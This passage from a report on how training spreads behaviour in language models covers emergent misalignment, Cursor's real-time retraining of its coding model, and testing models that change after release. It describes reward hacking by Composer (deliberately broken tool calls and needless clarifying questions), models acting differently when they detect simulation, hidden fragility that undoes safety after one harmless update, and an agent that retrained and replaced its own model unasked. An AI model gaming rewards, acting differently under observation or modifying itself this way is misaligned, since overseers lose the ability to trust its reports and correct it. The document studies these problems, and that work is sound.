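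The third row seems to contradict OpenAI's experience. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and goblins trained under it also stayed largely confined. Shared weights allow a behaviour to spread but don't determine how far. The fourth row partly explains the difference, since commercial models go through several rounds of training, many of them under generic prompts. But that row overstates the persona's effect, because training without a system prompt had already put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts. The persona stage added about 22 percentage points.

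The difference from OpenAI's case may also be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's goblins were also concentrated in one setting. In the third row, goblins were about 160 times as common with the training prompt as with others, compared with about 78 times in ChatGPT. OpenAI's goblins drew attention because ChatGPT gives so many answers and because the habit grew with each new model.

The second row shows a way to limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a term to the loss:

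L = L_task + D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_θ)

The last term, a KL divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of the model in training, f_θ, have moved from those of the original model, f₀, when there is no system prompt. In the two-weight example, it penalises changes to w₀, so training has to raise w₁ instead. The penalty cut goblins under other prompts from about 50% to 6% without weakening the habit under the training prompt. The penalty worked here because the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to preserve. Penalising changes to default answers would not have prevented the GPT-4o error, because OpenAI was trying to change the default.

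### Emergent misalignment

Training can also spread more harmful behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant, without warning, supplies insecure code the user doesn't want. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

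Two control groups helped to show what caused the misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, so the code alone couldn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns to be an assistant with bad intentions from the examples without such a request, whereas the teaching examples don't imply bad intentions.

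Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether ordinary precautions would remove the effect. They diluted the bad examples with good ones, or trained on good examples afterwards. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collected 100 answers to each. They also asked versions with a cue from the training data, which was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string for the code, and a mention of fish or the sea for a set of poisonous fish recipes.

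| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three of the questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chats | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Even a small share of good chats in the training data nearly eliminated misaligned answers to plain questions, but many remained when the cue was present. The model trained on fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Training on good chats afterwards worked much better but did not remove the problem completely. The teaching examples were not entirely safe either. GPT-4.1 models trained on them gave misaligned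 answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing a class, as the examples did, while GPT-4o almost never did.

These results matter for release tests because a developer's training data mixes bad examples with many good ones. The model trained on the recipes would pass a test that never mentions fish. Similarly, checking ChatGPT's default answers would have found only a few of the goblins.

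Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it more brittle than earlier work had implied. Differences in answer length explained much of why a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) sharply reduced misalignment by changing only the format of the training data, for instance from requests for advice to coding tasks.

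*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that addresses how misalignment is measured. Many studies use a few dozen questions or fewer, and the misalignment rates they report change with the questions, the grading model and the cut-off for a bad answer. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, which can look like misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They removed test items from the same subject area as the training data and measured competence separately.

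Emergent misalignment still appeared, while models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none. But models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed. A single percentage, including any in the table above, is therefore little help in predicting what a model will do.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think that training strengthens a misaligned persona already in the model, others point to the intentions that the examples imply, and others to the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activations in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions. That fits the two-weight example, in which both kinds of answer depend on the same w₀, but it does not explain why the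 shifts are similar.

Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary run. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training data. In another run, when the examples of good behaviour came only from health conversations, the model also became less prone to deception in other areas. A developer can't write a training example for every situation, so it relies on this kind of spread and would lose much of the benefit of training if every lesson were confined to the setting where the model learned it.

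The insecure-code experiments resemble the goblin incident more than the flattery incident. In both the experiments and the goblin incident, training in one setting changed behaviour in others. The GPT-4o update rewarded agreeable answers in ordinary chats and produced them there, so its main fault was the reward. The experiments used deliberately bad examples, whereas nobody was trying to cause either incident. User ratings would be riskier still if people tried to manipulate them.

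### Detecting and reversing the errors

Both errors passed through planned training, testing and release. Testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before launch, and OpenAI could have stopped the release then. Testing gave no such warning about the goblins, because a single mention of a goblin doesn't make an answer wrong, and OpenAI notes that the habit did not lower any test score.

Controlled training was more useful after release than before it. The GPT-4o update had a known date, so staff knew what had changed when complaints arrived, and they had a saved checkpoint to restore. They identified the problem within about three days and had reversed the update two days later. Training records also helped OpenAI find the source of the goblins, because it could compare answers and rewards from the same tasks.

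But OpenAI took about four months to trace the goblins, and by then it had no convenient version to go back to. The habit had grown gradually across several models, and a checkpoint from before GPT-5.1 would have been badly out of date. Because of the delay, GPT-5.5 picked up the habit too. With shorter gaps between releases, a developer could correct such an error sooner but would have less time to notice it before the next training run. Cursor, which retrains its coding model every few hours, has also had to deal with unintended rewards.

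OpenAI made its quickest repairs by changing the model's instructions rather than its weights. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and later added the ban on goblins to Codex. These instructions take effect as soon as the model reads them, but they can only partly counteract the effects of training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

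Storing each user's preferences separately would have limited both errors. Only people who liked flattery would have had flattering assistants, and only those who chose the Nerdy personality would have seen the mentions of goblins. But separate storage could also have made the flattery harder to detect. OpenAI noticed it because the whole service changed over two days and many people complained at once. If the change had happened gradually in separate memories, each user would have seen only their own assistant become more agreeable, and those who enjoyed it most would have had the least reason to report it.

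## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every five hours

OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT were weeks or months apart. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, described how it retrained Composer, its own coding model, on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. This is the strongest evidence from commercial use that a language model's weights don't have to stay fixed between major releases.

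SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and later renamed the product Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The software that runs its coding agents remained in use after the renaming, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### A first trial with Tab

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

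Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple example. Suppose a suggestion should appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

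This is above 0 only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to raise its reward learns to make no suggestion below that level. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the length of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

To avoid showing weak suggestions, Cursor changed Tab's own weights instead of training a separate filter, because Tab already computes far more about the code than a small filter can. GitHub's Copilot had a separate filter in 2022. It used 11 features, including the programming language, and hid anything that scored below 15%.

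The company reports that the new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the 28% is a relative increase, nearly all the improvement came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 in the same situations and users would still accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

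### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains on reactions to the current checkpoint, called on-policy data. The reason lies in the formula for the update. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the direction that raises the average reward J is

∇J = average of R · ∇log π(a | s)

where s is the situation (the state of the user's code), a is what the model did, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to that action. The average has to run over actions that the present model chose. After an update, the old data describes a model that no longer exists.

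If an old checkpoint made a certain bad suggestion in 80% of similar situations and training has cut this to 20%, the suggestion appears four times as often in the old data as in the current model's output. Another training step on that data would push against it four times too hard. Developers can correct for this by reweighting old examples, but the correction gets noisier the more the two checkpoints differ. Old data also contains no reactions to habits that only the new checkpoint has.

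To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and watch how people respond to it. For Tab, this took one and a half to two hours per step. The controlled training described earlier finishes before release, but here each release supplies the data for the next step, so users take part in the training run.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It is an agent that reads and edits files, searches a codebase and runs commands in a terminal. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with these steps:

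1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training program works out how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test sets and looks for significant regressions, meaning abilities that have got worse.
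6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

One of the test sets is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task needs changes to 181 lines of code, described in a request only 390 characters long. Other tests check how the model handles interruptions, or whether it edits code when someone has only asked a question.

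Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte and are hard to move. During the model's main training run, Cursor sent only the differences between successive versions, which came to a few gigabytes. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says that real-time training uses the same technology. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the infrastructure company Fireworks, adds that a server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

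Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions instead. Cursor can simulate a user's computer quite well, but simulating the user is much harder. Cassano also reports that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

Simulation lets a model try the same task 16 or 128 times, so the training program can compare good and bad attempts. With a real user the model gets one attempt, and if that fails, it's difficult to tell whether the model did badly or the task was very hard. Each real-time update therefore needs a large batch, and many processors sit idle while Cursor collects it. The model also has to be good before real-time training starts, because there is no feedback if people won't use it. Dzhulgakov calls real-time training the "cherry on top", after the model has learned to reason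 and use tools in simulation.

### What improved

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, a trial on separate groups of users like OpenAI's.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor measured these figures itself and did not publish the number of participants, the length of the test or the starting rates. If the changes are relative and 70% of edits stayed in the code before, about 71.6% stayed afterwards. That gain is small, but in a product with many users it would apply thousands of times a day. Each gain can also be small because Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

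The first two measures are also imperfect signs of quality. An edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has checked it, and a user can stop complaining because they have given up. Both measures may be close to what the training rewarded, in which case some improvement would be unsurprising. Outsiders can't check this because Cassano would not discuss Composer's reward signal. The fall in latency is easier to interpret, because a shorter wait is an improvement if the work is no worse.

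### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the messages Composer sends to make the surrounding software read a file or run a command. A call in the wrong form does nothing. Cursor at first threw out training examples that contained these broken calls. Composer then learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail.

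For example, suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. If the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task, a proper attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, so they didn't change the weights, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes proper attempts at this task less likely and broken calls more likely. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.8 on average, so a broken call has no advantage. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, less than the −0.6 average for a proper attempt at the hard task.

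In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to recognise than the first because asking is often right, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

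Tab also earns 0 for doing nothing, and the rule worked as intended there because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. In Composer the same rule was a loophole, because a user who asks for a bug fix and gets an unnecessary question has lost time and still has the bug.

### Whether users expose the exploits

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and computes rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work won't put up with it, and their reactions help Cursor find the weakness the model exploited.

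The editing case partly supports this. An agent that stops editing is no use to a programmer, and the change showed up in the product's statistics. But Cursor says it found the problem through monitoring, not user complaints, and somebody had to decide to track the editing rate. Cursor does not explain how it found the broken tool calls.

The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and in both cases it didn't. Users can expose an exploit only if it bothers them soon enough for them to react, and GPT-4o's flattery pleased many of the people whose ratings had encouraged it. Programmers are harder to please with flattery because they can see whether the code runs. But some faults take longer to appear, and an edit with a security hole may stay in a codebase for a year and count as a success the whole time.

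Cheating in a simulation is also easier to detect than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents, before any user was involved.

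That difference in timing matters more than how many exploits each method catches. A failed attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time, as Dzhulgakov points out, whereas a strange answer in the real product spoils somebody's work. Real users are a useful extra check on the reward, but each exploit disrupts their work until Cursor fixes it.

### Why it works for programming

Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, which leaves time to collect a batch of reactions, train on it and test the result in the same afternoon. The reactions are also easy to record, because Cursor can check whether the code is still there. By comparison, OpenAI would probably never find out whether ChatGPT's advice on a business plan had worked.

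Composer also has a narrow job. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space and says that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product. Losing general knowledge through fine-tuning would be a serious fault in ChatGPT. Catastrophic forgetting can still occur in Composer, but it does less harm there because the model can lose a good deal of trivia before a programmer notices. Its developers also have fewer abilities to protect and can concentrate their tests on one kind of work.

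The five-hour cycle may not last, even in programming. As agents take on longer jobs, users will check on them less often, perhaps every few hours. Their feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because they will be judging finished work. Cassano therefore expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the interval again, after first shortening it to find stable training settings.

### One model for everybody

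Every session in a batch contributes to a single change in Composer's shared weights, θ, so the updates are not a form of per-user memory. If a batch contains a billion tokens, a long session of 100,000 tokens makes up 0.01% of it. A programmer who corrects Composer's style in the morning may get a slightly different model in the evening, but the change reflects what thousands of other people did that day. If half of them prefer short functions and half prefer long ones, their feedback largely cancels out.

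Individual preferences still reach Composer as text. Its context window includes past messages from the user, and Cursor tests how well it follows users' written rules. Composer therefore keeps per-user memory separate from its core weights, as ChatGPT does, but its weights change more often.

Pooling also makes the short cycle possible. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Suppose Cursor needs a million sessions for a useful update and collects them in five hours. A company whose programmers produce 1,000 sessions in that time would get an update about 32 times as noisy. It would need 1,000 cycles, or about seven months, to gather a million sessions, and by then Cursor would probably have released a better general model. A single programmer would need far longer.

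Jackson and colleagues nevertheless planned to explore versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A very large company might produce enough data to train its own version, and its programmers share habits that differ from other programmers'. A company's version would fall between per-user memory and core-weight learning, since it would be separate for each customer but shared by all of that customer's employees.

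### Recommender systems with weights for each user

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a feed or a shop, had already put personal weights into a live training loop. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described one called Monolith in 2022. Systems of this type store a short row of numbers for every user and every item, such as a video. In the simplest version, the chance that user u clicks on item i is

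p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = e_u · v_i

Here e_u is the user's row, v_i is the item's row, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. After a click, a gradient step changes the user's row:

e_u ← e_u + η(1 − p)v_i

Her row moves towards the item she clicked on, so similar items score higher for her. No other user's row changes, but the item's row also moves a little, which affects everyone who might see it.

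Monolith combined such rows with a larger network that all users shared. It trained continuously on a stream of clicks and other actions, and copied the rows that had changed to the live servers about once a minute, so a user's personal parameters followed their interests within minutes. The shared network's weights changed more slowly, so Monolith could copy them less often, for example once a day.

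Personal weights are practical here because they are small. A row of 64 numbers at four bytes each takes 256 bytes, so rows for 100 million users need about 26 gigabytes, compared with 17 petabytes for the personal adapters considered earlier. The server reads only the rows it needs and runs the same network for everyone. Li's memory rows for language models have a similar structure, though they store facts rather than tastes.

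People also give a recommender much more feedback than a programmer gives Composer. Someone can watch or skip a hundred videos in an evening, and each choice is a training example for that person's row. A mistake in the row leads to some dull videos, and the next few skips begin to correct it. Composer writes new code instead of ranking existing items, so a bad update can affect its work in many more ways, and one programmer provides too few reactions to correct it.

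### Whether the loop still runs

Cursor has published little about real-time training since it described the results for Composer 1.5. In the interview, a few weeks after Composer 2 launched in March 2026, Cassano confirmed that the company was using real-time training and shipping new versions every few hours, but he did not say which version of Composer this applied to.

The announcement of Composer 2.5 in May attributes its gains to simulated training, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and written hints at the points where the model went wrong. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the same account. Neither mentions real-time training, nor do Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). This is only weak evidence that Cursor has stopped real-time training, because launch announcements describe training done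 before release, and real-time training starts afterwards.

None of these announcements offers a model tailored to one organisation. Grok 4.5 was instead deliberately trained on a broader mix of data, including research papers and office work. Cursor said in July that it would keep Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, but by November the models menu on its homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok.

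Users' sessions still affect the weights through a slower process. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers and agents worked together, and Cursor and SpaceXAI released it as a new model.

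## Safety tests of a model that changes after release

Cursor tests every new checkpoint of its coding model before release, so people only use versions that have passed. A test result applies only to the version tested, so if the weights changed during every conversation, users would soon have a model that nobody had tested. This is the main safety argument for keeping weights fixed between releases.

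The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the argument with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. When evaluators ask it to write malware, it refuses and passes the test. If its weights stay fixed, users get the model that the evaluators tested. If its weights also update in response to users' reactions, CodeBot learns from users such as security professionals, who object to a refusal because their task is legitimate and are satisfied when it gives in. Over thousands of conversations, it learns that an objection is usually a good reason to comply. Six months later, it may help people it would once have refused, although nobody attacked it and every update was small.

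Stephanie Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current safety tests cost too much to run on every new version of a model that updates continually. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day. Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable, because a model that learns from all its conversations, including those with evaluators, can get better at passing without behaving better anywhere else.

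A pass on a safety test does not generally carry over to the model's next version, even when the update is small and the data harmless, so developers can't rely on it to avoid the work of retesting.

### Two models that answer every test alike

Different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Consider a model with two weights, whose output for an input x is

y = w₂w₁x

In model P, the weights w₁ and w₂ are both 1. In model Q, w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 10. The product is 1 in both, so each model returns the number it receives, and no one can distinguish them by asking questions.

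Each model now trains for one step on one example, with input x = 1 and correct answer 1.1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. Both models answer 1, so both have an error of −0.1. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂ times x, and for w₂ it is the error times w₁ times x.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Answer to 3 before the step | 3 | 3 |
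| Weights after the step | (1.01, 1.01) | (0.2, 10.001) |
| Answer to 3 after the step | 3.06 | 6.00 |

The large w₂ in model Q makes the gradient for w₁ ten times as large as in model P, and then multiplies the change in w₁ when the model computes its answer. Suppose 6 is a forbidden answer to 3, as instructions for a bomb would be to a question about bombs. Both models pass every test before the update, but only Q gives the forbidden answer afterwards, even though the training example did not involve the number 3.

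### The theorem

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a general version of this result. Let O be a set of pairs (x, y), where y is an answer that the model must not give to the question x. A model f with weights θ is aligned with respect to O if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Let V be the data used for an update, and let θ⁺ be the weights after one gradient step on V. The model is robust to V if it is still aligned with the weights θ⁺, whatever the learning rate η. The theorem covers every non-empty O and V, apart from some special cases, and has two parts:

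1. A model can be aligned without being robust to V.
2. No test that looks only at the model's answers can establish that it is robust, even with an unlimited number of questions.

The proof works like the example with P and Q, but with tables of weights in place of single numbers. It treats the last part of a network as two tables, W₁ and W₂, that the model applies one after the other. For any table A that has an inverse,

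(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

Inserting A therefore leaves every answer unchanged but changes the gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that for any forbidden answer, some choice of A makes the model give that answer after a single gradient step on V. The data in V can be entirely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden question.

A second theorem shows that there is no fixed upper limit on how much bad behaviour a model can hide in this way. The number of forbidden answers can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units in the network. In an experiment with adapters of rank 2 to 16, the number of random sequences that a model could conceal until an update rose roughly in line with the rank.

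The definition of robustness is strict because it allows steps of any size. Even model P would answer 6 if its learning rate were about 41 times as high. Failing to meet the definition is therefore not alarming in itself, and the effect of a step of ordinary size matters more in practice.

### One step on 32 harmless examples

Bakman and colleagues trained versions of two open models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, to be fragile. They then updated the fragile and ordinary versions with one gradient step, at a learning rate of 0.0001, on 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

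The tests covered three kinds of behaviour. The safety test used AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. The honesty test used trivia questions, and a model fails it if it starts to give deliberately false answers. The privacy test used facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

| Model | Safe answers | Correct trivia answers | Forgotten facts revealed |
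|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama, before | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama, after | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile Llama, before | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile Llama, after | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary Mistral, before | 85.2% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary Mistral, after | 80.9% | 67.2% | 15.0% |
| Fragile Mistral, before | 94.8% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Fragile Mistral, after | 4.4% | 12.6% | 100% |

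Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored better than the ordinary one on safety and privacy, so someone choosing between them on those scores would have picked the fragile one.

Safety fell less on two other sets of harmful questions, where the fragile models still gave safe answers 43% to 54% of the time. The size of the drop also depended on the data in the update. The fragile Llama's safety score was 22.3% after a step on Dolly, another collection of general instructions, but 92.3%, almost as high as before, after a step on school mathematics problems. A developer who repeated the safety test after only the mathematics update would have noticed very little change. With a learning rate ten times lower, Bakman and colleagues could not produce a model that passed the tests and then failed after the update.

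Bakman and colleagues say they do not know whether such extreme fragility ever arises in normal training. Their results for ordinary models are mildly reassuring. They updated the two models on four datasets each, and the largest fall in the AdvBench score was from 85.2% to 78.6%. But two models are a small sample, and each update was only one step, far less than a normal training run.

Unlike P and Q, the fragile language models and the ordinary ones did not give identical answers, so a sufficiently thorough test might have exposed the fragile models before the update. Bakman and colleagues reply that large models have enough spare capacity to behave well on any fixed set of known tests.

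The theorem matters most to people who download a model from a source they don't trust and then fine-tune it. A developer that trained its own model has less reason to suspect a hidden fault. It can also update a private copy and test it before anyone uses it, as controlled training does. The theorem rules out relying on a test done before the update, but it doesn't undermine a new test of the updated model.

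### Harmless data in ordinary fine-tuning

Models that nobody has tampered with can also become less safe, but this takes more training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three ordinary open models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. One pass through the 15,000 general instructions alone takes about 470 gradient steps at their batch size.

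Harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded 2.1% of the time on the original Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and an average of 36.7% of the time during the four tasks. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose from 3.2% to an average of 44.2%. The averages are rough because the rates varied widely between stages of training, but increases this large are hard to attribute to noise.

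The damage came disproportionately from certain examples. For each training example i, Bach and colleagues calculated the size of its gradient,

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i; θ)‖

which shows how strongly the example pushes on the weights. Examples with large gradients did the most harm. Many of them had very short answers, such as a single label, whereas the model had learned to answer at length. Training on them moved the model's outputs back towards those of the original base model, which had not yet had any safety training.

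Bach and colleagues therefore trained only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median. This cut the average success rate of harmful requests to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 and 18.3% for Llama. Capping the size of large gradients helped much less (31.2% for Qwen2.5), so the content of the examples seems to matter as well as the size of their gradients. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

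Even with the filter, harmful requests succeeded on Llama nearly six times as often after the training as before it. The method also increases computation by 51%. It is a useful precaution for a company that retrains often, but the company would still have to repeat its safety tests.

It can only do that if it knows about the update. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to.

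### Testing how a system develops

If a system learns too often for anyone to test each version, evaluators could study how it tends to change, as Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose three levels of continual learning appeared earlier, propose. They use "trajectory" to mean the sequence of behaviours that a system goes through, and they want evaluators to test trajectories as well as the version on release day.

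The evaluators' first tool is a sandbox in which many copies of the system each run through a long series of simulated sessions. Some sessions follow a script, some use simulated users who react to what the system does, and some let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals the evaluators switch learning off, run ordinary safety and capability tests, and switch it on again. For CodeBot, they could simulate six months of sessions with users who object to its refusals and plot how often it gives in.

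The second tool is a monitor trained on these runs. It takes a system's current state and likely next inputs, and predicts how the system will behave some sessions later. If it predicts trouble, the developer can pause the system's learning or roll it back before the trouble starts.

A sandbox would expose a fragile model like Bakman's because it actually updates the model, but only if the simulated data resembled the real data closely enough. A sandbox with only mathematics problems would not have revealed the fault.

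Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes useless, as in weather forecasting. If a difference between two copies doubles with each session, then after ten sessions a difference of 0.001 has grown to about 1. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every run in the sandbox might settle into a good pattern while a rare series of conversations leads to a bad one.

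Testing with many simulated users gives only limited assurance. If 1,000 simulated users all get a well-behaved assistant, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar users will get a badly behaved one. In a service with 100 million users, that still allows for up to 300,000 badly behaved assistants. The estimate also assumes that the simulated users are like the real ones, but an attacker would deliberately behave differently from them.

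The proposal is mostly untried, so nobody knows yet how serious these obstacles are for real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with today's chatbots and their memories, and designing future systems to be predictable, for example by limiting how much they can learn before a check.

### Proving a limit on the update

Another approach is to restrict the update so that it cannot do serious harm. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around the current weights in which every possible setting of the weights meets a requirement. If φ measures how badly the model does on a question x with the right answer y, the requirement is

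average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

The developer can then train on any data with any method. If the new weights fall outside T, the software moves them to the nearest point inside it.

In the simplest version, T gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the developer of model Q keeps w₁ between 0.08 and 0.12 and w₂ between 9 and 11. The answer to 3 must then lie between 3 × 0.08 × 9 = 2.16 and 3 × 0.12 × 11 = 3.96, so no update can make it 6. The harmful step would have moved w₁ to 0.2, but the software stops it at 0.12, and the model answers 3.60. Limiting the weights gets around the theorem because the developer looks at the weights as well as the answers.

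The outputs of large language models are much harder to bound. If every weight may vary by 10%, a chain of two weights can raise the output by up to 21%, and a chain of 50 can multiply it by about 117. The method also tends to overestimate the range of possible outputs, more so as the number of layers grows. Keeping the guarantee requires limits on the early layers so tight that those layers can hardly learn.

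The experiments avoided this difficulty by using small networks or changing only a final layer. One used a network that recognises handwritten digits. In others, large language models turned text into lists of numbers, and the method updated only a single layer that classified these lists as hate speech or not, or as positive or negative reviews. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the old task, and its accuracy on the new task was usually close to that of ordinary methods. Nobody has shown such a guarantee for a whole chatbot.

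The guarantee also covers only what the requirement measures, and the developer has to estimate that from a sample. With 1,000 test questions and 95% confidence, the measured error rate has to be about 3.9 percentage points below the limit to allow for chance. That margin is acceptable for a classifier, but a guarantee about average accuracy is of little use for a rule such as "never help anyone make a nerve agent".

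### When a fixed model becomes unsafe

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a fixed system can also become unsafe, because the world around it changes. For example, a robot arm that repeats one movement in a factory seems to have a constant task, but its joints wear and its aim drifts. The original test result is then out of date, even though the software has not changed.

Some argue that a system should keep learning after release if the world is too complex for it to master in advance and if it still receives a reliable reward signal. Cursor's Tab is one of their examples. Another is the system that Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, has used since 2021 to match drivers to passengers. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. The system learns from the results as they come in, and Lyft credits it with more than $30 million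 in extra revenue a year. Before introducing it everywhere, Lyft repeatedly switched between the old and new systems in live use and compared the results.

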